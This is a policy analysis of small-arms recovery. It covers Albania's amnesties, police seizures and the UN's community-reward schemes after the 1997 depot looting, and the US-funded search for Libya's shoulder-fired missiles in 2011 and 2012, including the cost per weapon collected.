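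The 2003 law weakens part of this argument. The police could still charge anyone they caught with a hidden gun, so the amnesty did not legally prevent the government from enforcing the ban. In practice, it let every owner claim he had been about to hand the weapon in, and it gave the government a reason to leave owners alone. But the government had already failed to prosecute in August 2002, when no amnesty was in force.

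The best argument for an amnesty is that without one, an owner who takes a rifle to the police is confessing to a crime. SEESAC (2019), a small-arms centre in Belgrade backed by the UN, recorded no voluntary surrenders in Albania between 2012 and 2016. Earlier, people did sometimes hand in weapons without an amnesty. In Tirana Times' *Albanians hand over arms and ammunition voluntarily* (2006), a police officer in the northern district of Mat described three people who had brought in a mortar, two rifles and an automatic rifle more than a year after the amnesty had expired. He said such cases were becoming more common there. But these surrenders took unusual trust in the local police, and they seem to have stopped by 2012.

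In its strategy for 2019 to 2024, the government argues that periodic amnesties of two or three months would bring in more weapons. The 2002 figures give some support to short amnesties, because owners with only three months are never far from the deadline. But if owners could count on another amnesty, a regular series would recreate the problem that Faltas and Paes described. It would work only if the police made it risky to keep a weapon between amnesties.

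### The 2017 amnesty

By 2017 keeping a weapon had become riskier. That year the police identified 1,090 people suspected of illegal possession and arrested 587 of them. The government also prepared the public better, running an awareness campaign in November and December 2016 before an amnesty from January to April 2017.

The amnesty brought in 1,603 firearms, 1,558 hand grenades and 580,634 rounds of ammunition. That is about 13 firearms a day from the whole country, and fewer than half as many weapons as the UN project had collected in five prefectures in the last five weeks before the 2002 deadline. An empty threat is a less convincing explanation for the low total this time. After twenty years, many of the looted weapons had probably left the country or stopped working, and the people who still had usable ones mostly wanted to keep them. Removing the grenades from people's homes was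 enough to make the amnesty worthwhile, and the government did not have to buy any of them.

This appears to have been Albania's last amnesty. A Socialist member of parliament, Xhemal Qefali, later proposed another for weapons taken in 1997. According to Taylor, in *Albanian Government Considering Gun Amnesty for Illegally Held Weapons*, the deputy interior minister, Besfort Llamallari, thought the idea worth considering because earlier amnesties had succeeded. SEESAC's *Regional Narrative Progress Report on the Implementation of the Roadmap* records that Albania had no legal framework for voluntary surrender and therefore ran no campaign in the second half of 2025.

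### Surrenders and seizures up to 2026

Since 2017 the police have recovered weapons almost entirely by seizing them. The table combines confiscations for 2015 to 2019 from UNDP (2024) with seizures for 2025 from SEESAC's *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) Reporting Framework* (2026).

| Year | Seized by the police | Voluntarily surrendered |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 705 | 0 |
| 2016 | 602 | 0 |
| 2017 | 503 | 1,603 (amnesty) |
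| 2018 | 514 | no figure |
| 2019 | 521 | no figure |
| 2025 | 690 | 0 |

The figures for different years are not strictly comparable. The 2025 figure consists of 645 weapons seized inland and 45 at or near the borders, and SEESAC's definition of a weapon includes air guns, alarm guns and deactivated firearms. The increase since 2019 may therefore come partly from a broader count. Albania's official figures are also inconsistent. The Government of Albania's *National Report of Albania on its Implementation of the United Nations Programme* (2020) gives 385 weapons collected in 2018 and 326 in 2019, well below UNDP's confiscation figures for those years. The report may have left out hunting guns or other civilian weapons, but it gives no explanation.

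Albanians who keep illegal weapons now face a real threat of prosecution. Albanian courts issued 262 guilty verdicts for illegal possession of weapons, ammunition or explosives in 2025, up from 219 the year before. But owners have no lawful way to surrender a weapon, so the threat gives them a reason to hide their guns better or throw them away. Montenegro, which has far fewer people, ran a surrender campaign, and residents handed in 676 illegal weapons in 2025 and another 2,075 whose legal status was unknown. Some Albanians would presumably surrender weapons too if they had a lawful way to do so.

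It is also unclear how many of the weapons the police now seize came from the depots. In 2025 the police checked 1,044 seized firearms against Interpol's database of illicit firearms and found 13 matches, 12 to guns stolen in Pristina and one to a gun stolen in Sofia. The database can identify a looted army rifle only if Albania has entered its serial number, so the other 1,031 could include many weapons from 1997 or very few. Alfapress' *Albania, the hub of arms trafficking in the Balkans* describes a market in both modern weapons and cheap ones from the looted depots. Recent seizures therefore provide little evidence about the recovery rate.

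Reports for 2026 cover individual operations, but there is no national total yet. In February the police searched the Shkodra house of a man they had arrested the previous September and found 11 firearms, 5,506 military cartridges and 35 metres of detonating cord (SEESAC 2026). Albanian Daily News' *Tirana Police Report High Crime Detection Rate, Major Drug and Weapons Seizures* (2026) describes an operation in the capital that produced 17 firearms, six hand grenades and about a kilogram of explosive. More recently, three phases of searches in Fier and Lushnja turned up four firearms and two hunting guns, according to BalkanWeb's *Të përdorura në ngjarje kriminale?*.

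Police operations of this kind can take weapons away from criminals, which an amnesty rarely does. In 2025 illegal weapons accounted for 92 of the 93 incidents in Albania in which somebody used a weapon or explosives to kill or injure, so seizing a weapon may matter more than collecting a rusty rifle in an amnesty. However, seizures will not recover all the weapons people keep at home. Nobody knows how many looted weapons are still in Albania, but if there were 100,000, the police would need about 145 years to seize them at the 2025 rate. In a draft strategy for 2025 to 2030, the Government of Albania (2025) still called unlicensed firearms and military ammunition in citizens' hands a serious threat to life and public order.

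The hand-over to the army has also stalled. At the end of 2025 the police supply centre was holding the weapons that the police meant to destroy, because the Ministry of Defence had no suitable place to store them. Only 51 of the 90 police stores and evidence rooms that hold weapons met the security standards.

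## Public works in return for weapons in Albania

In 1998 Albania's government asked the United Nations to help it buy back the looted weapons. The UN refused to pay individual owners and offered public works to their communities instead. Between 1999 and 2003 it ran three such schemes, which collected about 20,000 weapons at a cost of $7.8 million.

### Why the UN would not pay cash

President Rexhep Meidani took the request to the UN Secretary-General, who sent his disarmament chief, Jayantha Dhanapala, to Albania in June 1998, according to the United Nations' *UN Pilot Project for Weapons Collections in Albania Holds First Meeting* (1999). According to Mugumya, Dhanapala's mission argued against a buyback because there were too many weapons to pay for, the cash would push up prices in a fragile economy, and donors would not reward people for breaking the law. The Small Arms Survey (2002)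 adds that cash might have created extra demand for weapons. UN officials told Naegele (2001), reporting from Tirana for RFE/RL, that cash payments would have encouraged theft.

The worry about inflation looks exaggerated. Todi Grazhdani, the police colonel who led the national collection, gave $100 a weapon as an example of a price that would have worked. At that price, all 550,000 weapons would have cost $55 million, or about 2 per cent of Albania's annual output. Spending that much over several years would probably not have raised prices much.

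The more serious danger was that paying for weapons would increase demand for them. Grazhdani himself thought that payments would start a trade in weapons, because the neighbouring countries were full of them. A government that pays less than smugglers will get only the guns they do not want, but if it pays more, traders will bring guns in from across the border. During the Kosovo war of 1999 smugglers were buying weapons all over Albania, so even a well-chosen price would soon have been wrong.

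The argument about expense is odd in retrospect, because the schemes the UN chose cost an average of $389 per weapon. But the UN could set the budget for roads and schools in advance, whereas a national cash offer would have committed it to paying for every gun people brought in.

The mission's alternative, weapons for development, drew on experience in West Africa, especially Mali. If a whole village gets a road in return for its weapons, a man who stole a rifle gains no more than a neighbour who did not, and he gets no cash to buy another.

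### Gramsh

The UN first tried exchanging public works for weapons in Gramsh, a poor district of about 55,000 people where unemployment was close to 40 per cent. The district had nine communes and 98 villages, and the organisers could work through the village leaders. Its Kalashnikov factory had gone bankrupt after communism fell, and according to Mugumya, people who had lost their jobs in the arms industry led the attack on the local depots.

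The organisers began by setting up committees at national, district and village level, where residents discussed what their area most needed. They also ran a campaign about the dangers of keeping weapons. Weapons collection came next, followed by the building work. At first, each community's reward was to depend strictly on how many weapons it handed in. The organisers later relaxed this rule to treat communities more equally and avoid tension between them.

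The police received vehicles, radios and training. Swadesh Rana, a UN disarmament official who had visited the more remote villages, said that criminals held only a small share of the weapons and that many residents kept theirs to protect themselves. Better-equipped police would give those residents less reason to stay armed.

The scheme in Gramsh aimed to collect 10,000 weapons, or roughly one per family. In seven months it collected 5,981, about one for every nine residents. UNDP, which ran the scheme with two other UN bodies, spent about $812,000 on ten public works, including roads, bridges, street lighting and telephone lines. Staff and running costs brought the total to $207 per weapon. UNDP argued that this figure would have been much lower if donors had let it spend additional money in the surrounding areas instead of restricting it to Gramsh.

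### Elbasan and Diber

The next scheme gives that argument little support. From 2000, UNDP offered much the same terms in two more districts, Elbasan and Diber, and the cost rose to $557 per weapon. The scheme collected 5,700 weapons in 20 months, about 285 a month compared with 854 in Gramsh. Naegele gives a total of 6,500, which would reduce the cost to $489 per weapon, still more than twice the Gramsh figure.

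Diber was the main disappointment. Elbasan yielded about as many weapons as Gramsh, so very few can have come from Diber, whichever total is used. High mountains and bad roads separated Diber from the rest of Albania, and its old market town lay just across the border in Macedonia, where ethnic Albanian insurgents were fighting in 2001. The programme's manager, Johan Buwalda, said residents told his staff that they were poor and would rather sell a weapon than hand it in.

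The link between weapons and rewards was also loose. Shkelqim Sina, the weapons adviser to the later competition, told Faltas and Paes about a village in Diber that got a road without surrendering any weapons. The scheme had counted weapons that the police confiscated there.

Generous public works in a few districts may also have slowed collection elsewhere. Faltas and Paes suspected that people in other places held on to their weapons, hoping a donor would come to them too. Men in Bajza, a commune on the border with Montenegro, told Mugumya that areas outside the pilot schemes had done this, keeping their weapons until projects started there. If so, people would have handed in some of these weapons sooner if nobody had offered a reward.

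### The 2002 competition

Lawrence Doczy took over as project manager in early 2002, a few months before collection was due to start in a much larger area, covering 15 of Albania's 36 districts in five of its twelve prefectures. He realised that he could not afford public works for every community that took part, even if the projects were smaller, so he had communities compete for prizes worth $20,000 to $50,000 each. To enter, a village or town neighbourhood only had to start handing weapons to the police.

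The project ranked the competitors by multiplying the number of weapons a community handed in by the number of weapons per family:

Score = weapons × (weapons ÷ families)

Ammunition and explosives counted only if communities tied on weapons. Dividing by the number of families was meant to give small villages a chance.

| | Families | Weapons handed in | Weapons per family | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
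| Village | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 16.0 |
| Town | 1,000 | 120 | 0.12 | 14.4 |

The village wins although the town has handed in three times as many weapons. The town would need 127 weapons in total to overtake it. A larger population still helps. If the town's families were as willing as the village's, the town would hand in 400 weapons and score 160.

Because the number of weapons enters the formula twice, a village that doubles the number it hands in quadruples its score. This gave communities a strong reason to bring in guns from elsewhere. Women in Bajza said they sometimes had to get weapons from neighbouring villages, and would even buy them if it meant having water in their houses. The police still received the guns, but a village could win the prize by collecting other people's weapons.

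Most competitors probably did not calculate so closely, because few of them knew the formula. A journalist in Kukes who had worked closely with the project complained, wrongly, that it ranked places by their total number of weapons and so favoured large ones. The project's own regional coordinator told her, also wrongly, that it ranked them by weapons per family. Faltas and Paes checked the collection statistics against the list of prizes and found that the project had largely followed the formula, although in several cases it gave the works to the whole commune or municipality instead of the winning village or quarter.

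They had expected the losers to be angry but found almost no sign of it. A teacher from Velipoja, which won nothing, said people were disappointed but that the project had still helped them by removing dangerous weapons from the village.

### What the schemes cost

The table uses the UNDP figures that Faltas and Paes report. The total for the competition is an estimate because collection had not quite finished when they wrote.

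| Scheme | Weapons | Public works | Staff and running costs | Total cost | Cost per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramsh | 5,981 | $812,000 | $424,000 | $1,236,000 | $207 |
| Elbasan and Diber | 5,700 | $1,777,000 | $1,399,000 | $3,176,000 | $557 |
| Competition | 8,500 (estimate) | $1,500,000 | $1,933,000 | $3,433,000 | $404 |
| All three | 20,181 | $4,089,000 | $3,755,000 | $7,845,000 | $389 |

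The 20,181 weapons equal 3.7 per cent of the official total looted in 1997. This slightly overstates the share of looted weapons recovered, because some of the 20,181 had not come from the depots.

The competition spent $176 on public works per weapon, compared with $136 in Gramsh, although it was meant to collect more weapons for the same money. Faltas and Paes think the cost of building many small works around the country probably used up whatever the competition saved. The share of the total spent on staff and running costs also rose, from about a third in Gramsh to more than half.

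The project's staff objected that $404 was unfair to them. After the government dissolved the police collection structure in August 2002, UNDP was still paying for people and equipment it could hardly use. The budget also covered work on gun control that had little to do with collecting weapons. When the staff counted only the 6,453 weapons from 2002 and the spending they considered relevant, they arrived at $297 per weapon. This is probably a better measure of what collection costs when the government cooperates. But it leaves out half the cost of running the cars, which a collection project needs, and is still well above the figure for Gramsh.

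### When a community reward can work

The evaluation of the Gramsh scheme in 2000 set out three conditions for success, and Faltas and Paes later added one more. Owners must believe they do not need their weapons and must not expect much money for them. People must know one another well enough to pressure anyone who refuses to take part. They must also see the weapons, to some degree, as common property.

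An example shows why the conditions are so demanding. Suppose a village of 100 families can win a road worth $50,000, or $500 per family, and one farmer has a rifle that he could sell for $250. If the village wins, he can use the road whether or not he gave up his rifle, and one rifle out of forty hardly changes the village's chances. If he thinks only of money, he should sell the rifle and let his neighbours win the road. He will hand it in only if it is worth very little to him, or if his neighbours make it uncomfortable to refuse.

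The scheme did badly in Diber, where owners could sell their weapons across the border. In Bajza, which had no army depots nearby, residents had bought their guns from looters, and some wanted their money back instead of a benefit for the whole commune. People in Kosovo also owned their weapons individually, and a collective offer there in the autumn of 2003 was not particularly effective, although other factors also had a large effect on the result.

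Many owners also thought they still needed a gun. Men in Mugumya's discussion groups recalled a fear that a village that gave up all its weapons would be open to attack from villages that had not. Alfred Moisiu, a former defence minister, told Naegele in 2001 that most people would not hand over their weapons because the country was still not secure.

The organisers of the competition chose where to work by asking the government for places with many weapons to recover, not by using the conditions. The Ministry of Public Order gave them a list of six prefectures, and they dropped one. They also avoided the most dangerous places and favoured rural areas near depots. These choices probably increased the number of weapons recovered, but they took the project away from the towns, where criminals were more likely to use guns. Some of the project's local staff complained about this.

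### What kinds of weapons came in

The competition's total is a poor measure of how much safer Albania became. Up to a third of the weapons may have been broken or corroded, though the project kept no record of their condition. Faltas and Paes suspect that these, together with blank-firing guns, spare parts, museum pieces and hunting guns, made up to half of what the competition counted largely irrelevant to safety. If they are right, each weapon relevant to safety cost about $800.

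The scoring rule encouraged this, because a rifle that would never fire again counted as much as a working Kalashnikov, while a box of good hand grenades normally counted for nothing. Sina regretted that the project had not emphasized explosives more. Doczy said he would have liked to do so, but had no time to work out how many bullets or grenades should equal one gun.

People handed in hardly any pistols, though police across the country also had trouble collecting them. The Small Arms Survey reproduces figures from the prime minister's security adviser that show how much the recovery rate varied by type of weapon.

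| Type | Looted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pistols | 38,000 | 170 |
| Kalashnikovs | 226,000 | 17,522 |
| Ordinary rifles | 351,000 | 66,995 |
| Machine guns | 25,000 | 11,643 |

The figures are incomplete, covering fewer than 100,000 recovered weapons when the police had counted almost 177,000 by September 2001. But the differences between weapon types are too large to be explained by incomplete counting. The state had recovered nearly half of the machine guns, about a fifth of the ordinary rifles and fewer than one pistol in 200. Pistols are easier to hide and sell than machine guns, and more useful for robbery and self-defence. Men in the villages that Mugumya visited also said that people handed in heavy weapons first and Kalashnikovs and pistols later.

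People also gave up about eight explosive items for every weapon in 2002, although the project had offered almost no reward for them. Faltas and Paes think that collecting these items did the most for public safety, because explosives and ammunition seemed to be the main cause of household accidents.

### Whether the rewards made the difference

The strongest evidence against the competition is that the police collected about as much in the seven prefectures without prizes as in the five that competed. The comparison is rough, and equal totals would mean that the competing prefectures collected about 40 per cent more each, on average. But the organisers chose those five partly because they expected to find many weapons there, so some difference was likely even without prizes.

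Faltas and Paes reply that the project influenced the other prefectures too, because its publicity was national and it pushed the police to work harder everywhere. This has some merit, but the 2002 opinion poll suggests that news of the prizes spread unevenly. Nearly 60 per cent of all respondents knew about the competition, compared with only 32 per cent in Durres, which was not part of it. People there may still have heard the general message about the dangers of keeping weapons, but that would be an argument for publicity, which costs far less than roads. The amnesty deadline also put pressure on weapon owners in all twelve prefectures.

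Almost 13 per cent of respondents who had once owned more weapons said they had surrendered them to the project. The share was more than twice as high in Gjirokaster, where the project had not yet worked, so some respondents credited it with weapons it could not have collected. They may have seen the campaign on television and not distinguished between the project and the police.

The presence of UNDP staff may also have helped. Buwalda said people trusted the process more when UNDP staff accompanied the police, because they could see that officers would not hide the weapons or use them. Many owners insisted on having project staff there when they handed something in. Women in Bajza said they trusted foreigners more than local officials. If the presence of foreigners was what persuaded people to hand in weapons, a few foreign observers might have achieved much of the same result without any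 building work.

In November 2003, Mugumya and his team held separate discussions with men, women and young people in Pishaj in Gramsh district, Shushica near Elbasan, and Bajza. Women in Pishaj and Shushica said they had wanted the guns out of their homes because any small quarrel could end in a shooting. "It was for our own good, not for the projects," they said. Young people in Shushica said much the same. Residents of Bajza, however, had seen what Gramsh received and handed in weapons to get works of their own.

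These were small groups in three places, and people like to give respectable reasons for what they did. But the participants also had a motive to exaggerate how much the rewards mattered, since earlier visits by researchers had usually led to new projects, and this makes the answers from Pishaj and Shushica more convincing. Those answers also fit Faltas and Paes's view that community rewards attract only weapons that people are "nearly ready to give up anyway". Such a reward will not disarm anyone who wants to stay armed, but it can still be worthwhile if it gets a grenade out of a bedroom a year earlier.

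### What the communities received

Faltas and Paes nevertheless concluded that the competition was worth the money, mainly because of its effect on local communities and on attitudes to guns. They were not entirely detached, since they had also worked on the evaluation of Gramsh, and the body that commissioned their study had its mandate from UNDP, whose project they were assessing. But they criticised UNDP sharply on other points, and some of the benefits were obvious.

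In the village of Matrazh, residents had carried water home on their backs until the project paid for a pipeline, to which they contributed labour and a little money. In Tropoja, local leaders of Albania's two main parties, normally hostile to each other, approached the project together. The benefit was less obvious in Kote, where $50,000 paid for a new central square and a few hundred metres of road that turned to mud at the edge of the settlement. But residents had badly wanted the square repaired and were proud of it.

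The Dutch ambassador, Johan Blankenberg, was not persuaded that the works were a separate benefit. He called them "small, hit-and-run efforts" that no donor would have paid for except to obtain weapons, and argued that they were therefore a cost of collection. Faltas and Paes partly agreed, because development agencies had by then moved away from such small projects. The net cost of collecting each weapon depends on how much the works were worth to residents. It was only $186, the amount spent on staff and running costs, if the works were worth what UNDP paid for them, and the full $389 if they were worth nothing.

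The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Most communities in the competition proposed projects they had already submitted to the Albanian authorities, who had no money to carry them out, so they did not invent the projects to please a foreign donor. But a planner who only wanted to help poor villages would not have chosen among them by the number of guns they had.

The villagers' opinions were mixed. In Shushica, young people said women no longer had to fear being waylaid by gunmen when they fetched water from the river. Men there rated the new water supply excellent, but women rated it only good because the water had not reached their homes. People in Bajza complained about a half-finished road and did not know which organisation had built it. Women in Pishaj said the new street lights were in the wrong places and would have preferred a wall along the riverbank to stop children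 falling in.

Women had little say in these choices, although many people credited them with persuading husbands and sons to give up their guns. When the women's groups listed 32 decisions about collection and public works, they attributed eight to ordinary men and two to ordinary women. Young people also felt left out. The boys wanted a playground or a youth club, and the girls wanted more hours of electricity a day.

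### Cash and the cost of collecting the rest

Faltas and Paes concede that a simple buyback would probably have collected as many weapons for less money, or more weapons for the same money. The size of the saving is hard to estimate. At Grazhdani's price of $100, with the same staff and running costs as the three schemes, each weapon would have cost $286, about a quarter less. A larger saving would have required a smaller staff, which is plausible because the competition's regional coordinators were mostly civil engineers who spent much of their time planning and supervising building work.

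Some buybacks elsewhere were expensive. After the mass shootings of 1996, Australia paid owners an average of about $260 for each newly banned gun, and Britain paid about $800, based on totals in the Small Arms Survey. These prices are a poor guide to Albania because both countries were rich and were compensating people for property they had owned legally.

Cash could have attracted the pistols and working Kalashnikovs that owners would not exchange for a share in a road, and it would have suited people in Bajza and Diber who thought of a gun as something to sell. But these were also the weapons that traders could most easily bring in from abroad to collect the payment. Faltas and Paes prefer public works wherever the conditions for them exist, because cash rewards lawbreakers directly and does nothing for their neighbours. The villagers in Mugumya's groups mostly agreed, favouring rewards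 for the whole community over payments to individuals, although some who had bought their guns wanted refunds.

Neither method was an affordable way to disarm the country. Faltas and Paes did not believe anyone could raise the $80 million needed to collect the roughly 200,000 remaining weapons at about $400 each. The total would be about $41 million at the Gramsh cost per weapon and about $111 million at the Elbasan and Diber cost.

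All three figures are probably too low, because they are based on the assumption that each remaining weapon would cost as much to collect as the earlier ones. Most people who were glad to be rid of their guns had already given them up. Those who still had one in 2003 were more likely to want it for protection, crime or sale, and a new village road would not persuade them to hand it in. Both the men's and the women's groups told Mugumya that strict gun laws would, and the men added that the state would have to enforce them.

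## The American effort to find, destroy and buy Libya's shoulder-fired missiles

The United States led and largely paid for the search for Libya's shoulder-fired missiles. It committed $40 million to securing Libya's weapons, and by December 2011 its specialists and their Libyan partners had accounted for about 5,000 missiles and components. But they had mostly searched army bunkers, and militias held many of the missing missiles. The militias did not want to give them up, so American officials discussed buying them. The officials never publicly confirmed a purchase, and no seller or price is known.

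### Money and contractors

The State Department had been helping other countries destroy shoulder-fired missiles since 2003, the year after terrorists fired two at an Israeli airliner in Mombasa, Kenya. By early 2012, according to Shapiro, it had helped more than 30 countries destroy nearly 33,000. Some of the largest batches came from governments that agreed to give up missiles they owned, such as Bosnia, which destroyed almost 6,000 in 2003 and 2004. In Libya, the Americans first had to find the missiles during a war.

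In April 2011 the department began funding the two mine-clearing charities that surveyed the looted depots in rebel territory. In June WBUR put the American grants at $486,000 for the Mines Advisory Group, which had another $290,000 from the British government, and $470,000 for the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action. By August the American total had reached $3 million. A State Department fact sheet, which ENEWSPF (2011) published on 26 August, describes the money as support for recruiting and training local bomb-disposal teams. By then the teams had cleared 450,000 square metres of land and destroyed 5.8 tons of munitions.

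The fact sheet includes five shoulder-fired missiles in that total. Three days earlier, *Libya's deadliest weapons not yet corralled* (Dozier and Birch, 2011) had quoted the Swiss foundation's director of operations as saying the teams had demolished nearly 30 SA-7 launchers. The department may have been using older figures, or the director may have been counting gripstocks or empty tubes. Either way, the charities had destroyed very few missiles in four months, because Qaddafi's forces still held most of them and looters had reached the rebel depots first.

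The budget grew quickly after Qaddafi lost Tripoli in August. In late September Shapiro announced at least another $10 million, according to CNAS's *U.S. Spending More to Help Libyans Secure Weapons Stockpiles* (2011). By mid-October Agence France-Presse's *US team seeking missing missiles in Libya* (2011) put the figure at about $30 million, and in November Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced in Tripoli that the total would be $40 million. The money was for all of Libya's conventional weapons, though much of it was meant for the missiles.

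The U.S. Department of State's annual report on weapons destruction, *To Walk the Earth in Safety 2013* (2013), lists where most of the money went.

| US fiscal year | Amount | Recipient and task |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $5.75 million | Rapid survey of unexploded munitions and help with destroying weapons, including missiles |
| 2012 | $17.8 million | Controlled Demolition, Inc., for a methodical inventory and reduction of the missile stocks |
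| 2012 | $4 million | Sterling International, for rapid assessments and for building up a Libyan agency to do the work |
| Total | $27.55 million | |

The first amount probably includes the charities' $3 million. About $12 million of the promised $40 million does not appear in the list. The department may have spent it after the 2012 fiscal year, or not at all. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom together gave nearly $6 million towards the inventory, and Germany helped to pay for the Libyan agency.

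### How the joint teams worked

When the rebels began to win in August 2011, the State Department sent Mark Adams, who headed its task force on these missiles, to Benghazi. He had to reach an agreement with the Transitional National Council, the rebels' interim government. Unlike in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had no army on the ground and did not control the roads, so its specialists joined search teams led by the council.

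The council had good reason to cooperate, because American and allied officials had made clear to the opposition in the spring that future assistance would depend partly on its help with the missiles. But this put pressure on the political leadership, while the missiles were held by militias that the council controlled only loosely.

The American specialists came from the State Department's Quick Reaction Force, which is made up of civilian bomb-disposal experts. According to James Madison University's *U.S. Department of State*, the force can now send a team anywhere in the world within 48 hours. In late September only six Americans were in Libya for this work, Adams and five contractors, and they hoped to form at least ten joint teams. Soon afterwards Good Morning America reported that nine teams were active, each with one American. In mid-October Shapiro said that 14 contractors were in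 the country and 50 more were on their way. Yet in late December Iowa State Daily's *U.S. considering weapons buyback for Libya* (2011) still counted only about a dozen American specialists travelling around the country. Most of the extra 50 had apparently not arrived or had not gone into the field.

Britain and France also took part, with Britain sending military and civilian experts. The campaign also included thousands of pamphlets in Arabic, English and French, according to International Peak Times' *U.S. launches campaign to track down Libyan missiles* (2011).

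At a depot, a team searched the bunkers one by one for missiles and packing slips. It disabled the missiles it found and left them to be destroyed later. CBS News' *Libya looks to reclaim 1,000s of missing missiles* shows technicians smashing the guidance systems with hammers. This was crude, but it suited a country where nobody could guard the depots, because a missile without a guidance system was useless to looters even if the team had no truck to take it away.

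The teams then blew up the disabled missiles in batches. In December 2011 they detonated dozens on the shore near Sidi Bin Nur, a village east of Tripoli (Agence France-Presse, *5,000 surface-to-air missiles secured in Libya*, 2011). CBS News watched the teams destroy 170.

### What the 5,000 included

American and British statements make it possible to follow the search from the autumn of 2011.

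| Date of figures | Storage areas | Bunkers | Missiles and components accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 20 | no figure | hundreds destroyed |
| November 2011 | more than 80 | no figure | no figure |
| December 2011 | no figure | no figure | about 5,000 |
| February 2012 | more than 120 | more than 1,500 | about 5,000 |
| April 2012 | most of them | more than 1,600 | 5,000 |
| August 2013 | 134 | 1,746 | about 5,000 |

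The total hardly changed after December 2011, although the number of bunkers searched kept rising. The figures are round and could miss a few hundred later finds, but the teams had clearly found most of what the bunkers contained within about four months. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD personnel help secure portable air defence systems* came to the same conclusion and reported that regional military councils and militias held most of the remaining missiles.

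The 5,000 is also a weaker result than it looks, because it mixes missiles with parts and includes missiles that the teams had not disabled. C. J. Chivers reported in a New York Times article, which The Hindu carried in December 2011, that the State Department's total included missiles the teams had disabled, missiles that had already been fired or destroyed, and missiles that militias still held. For those held by militias, "accounted for" meant only that a team knew where they were. The British wording was similar, covering items that the teams had "secured, disabled or confirmed as destroyed".

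The American wording became stronger over time. By August 2013 the State Department wrote that Libyan officials and its own experts had "accounted for, secured, and eliminated" the 5,000. Its worldwide totals make this hard to believe. By June 2011, before the joint teams started, American programmes had destroyed 32,500 missiles worldwide since 2003. In August 2013 the department put the total at over 33,000. If it had eliminated 5,000 Libyan missiles in between, the total should have been at least 37,500. The department may have left Libya out of the worldwide count, or counted only complete weapons. But the demolitions that officials and reporters described at the time also numbered only in the hundreds.

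The cost per missile is therefore hard to estimate. Dividing the $5.75 million for the first year by 5,000 gives $1,150 per item. The money also paid for clearing unexploded bombs, which inflates this figure, but many of the items were not recovered missiles, which lowers it by much more. If the teams destroyed 1,000 missiles, the same sum works out to $5,750 each.

Even so, the first search was probably worth the money. Unguarded bunkers full of missiles were the easiest source for smugglers, and a few dozen people closed off many of them in one autumn. Shapiro later drew on this experience to plan for the possible fall of Syria's government. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ever Vigilant*, he stresses that the department had people in Benghazi looking for missiles as soon as it could.

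### Help for the neighbouring countries

The United States also tried to prevent attacks with any missiles that left Libya. By late August 2011 the task force had sent two groups of experts to Mauritania, Egypt, Algeria, Tunisia, Mali, Morocco, Niger and Chad. They explained the danger, offered help with border security and advised on protecting aircraft. Shapiro later said they had visited all of Libya's neighbours before Qaddafi lost Tripoli, but the department's list does not include Sudan, which borders Libya.

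American help with airports followed a method that the Department of Homeland Security already used in other countries. A shoulder-fired missile can hit an aircraft only from within about five kilometres, which limits the places from which somebody could attack a plane during take-off or landing. American inspectors identify those places around an airport and help the host government plan for the threat. The task force also trains border and airport staff to recognise the missiles and their parts, which are easy to mistake for ordinary pipes or other weapons.

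Some of this work was useful against missiles from any source. But Shapiro gave no figures for how much equipment Libya's neighbours received or how many airports the Americans inspected. Talks with eight governments also did not close several thousand kilometres of desert border, and in October 2011 Shapiro was still discussing border security with the neighbours.

### What officials did not know in 2012

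In his February 2012 speech Shapiro said he thought militias held a substantial number of missiles, but he had no precise figure. He also could not rule out that some had left the country, though two months earlier he had seen no "firm evidence" of it, according to ABC News Radio's *State Dept* (2011). Libya's interim government had no better information. One of its military officials had said in October 2011 that about 5,000 missiles were unaccounted for, but no inventory supported the number.

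The second phase of the programme was meant to answer some of these questions. In December 2011 the new Libyan defence ministry signed its first agreement with a foreign government, which allowed the Americans to help it make an inventory of all its weapons, not only the missiles. It also set up a Libyan mine action centre to run the work. Adams expected the inventory to take up to a year. The plan was to train former fighters to clear the bombed depots, which would also give them jobs. Two mobile teams would stay ready to deal with any missiles that turned up elsewhere. In a third phase, the Americans would help Libya bring its depots up to modern standards.

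The State Department wrote that Controlled Demolition made limited progress in early 2012 because of political instability, poor security and weak Libyan institutions. In August 2013 the department still did not know the full extent of the losses, because its teams could reach only some of the depots and there were no reliable stock records. The largest contract in the programme had not yet produced the inventory it was meant to provide. Nearly all the recorded results had come from the cheap, hurried search of 2011.

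An inventory would have covered only the government's missiles, and the militias' missiles were more worrying. Shapiro expected the militias to hand theirs over as their fighters joined the national army. But many commanders believed, wrongly in his view, that the missiles were useful against ground forces. The Small Arms Survey adds that armed groups saw them as economically valuable and as political leverage. Commanders could join the new army on paper and still keep their men and missiles.

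### Whether the Americans bought any missiles

By December 2011 American officials had concluded that searching was not enough. Chivers reported that they were discussing a purchase programme with the interim government, and that Shapiro had raised the idea with the new defence minister that month. Under the proposal, the United States would supply money and technical help. The Libyan government would buy missiles from militiamen and others who had picked them up, then destroy the missiles or lock them in its arsenals.

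The proposal had no budget or price. One official expected the Libyans to set prices themselves after testing the market. He and others spoke anonymously because the programme would be classified if the two governments approved it. CBS News also reported an American offer to help Libya buy the missiles from the militias.

Officials neither confirmed nor denied any of this in public. On 23 December Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, said that the United States was considering a variety of methods. According to the Iowa State Daily, he said he could not discuss the specifics of a classified programme, which sounds like a partial admission. But another account of his remarks, *US has found 5,000 missiles in Libya*, says only that he refused to confirm the rumours. Government Executive reported that when a reporter asked Shapiro about a buyback in February 2012, he would not comment on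 acquisition programmes "other than to say we're looking at every possible tool".

A more definite claim had appeared in August 2011, when Cohen (2011), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, wrote that the State Department had given $3 million to two non-profit groups to find people selling Libyan missiles and buy the weapons on the black market. This is almost certainly a confused account of the money for the two mine-clearing charities. The sum, the month and the number of groups all match, but the department's fact sheet and Shapiro's later speech both describe the work as clearing munitions and securing loose weapons, and neither mentions buying anything. The charities may still have bought a missile or two, but nobody involved has said so.

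The idea was plausible because the United States bought missiles elsewhere. WBUR's June 2011 report mentions discreet payments to governments such as Yemen's for their stocks. But a government selling old missiles is a much easier partner than a militia, because it can hand them all over at once and has less reason to fear its neighbours' militias.

There is no record of the Americans buying missiles in Libya, which the programme's secrecy would explain if they did. The results suggest that any purchases were small. The State Department's total for Libya was about 5,000 both before the proposal and twenty months later, and armed groups still held thousands of missiles in early 2014.

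### How a missile buyback can go wrong

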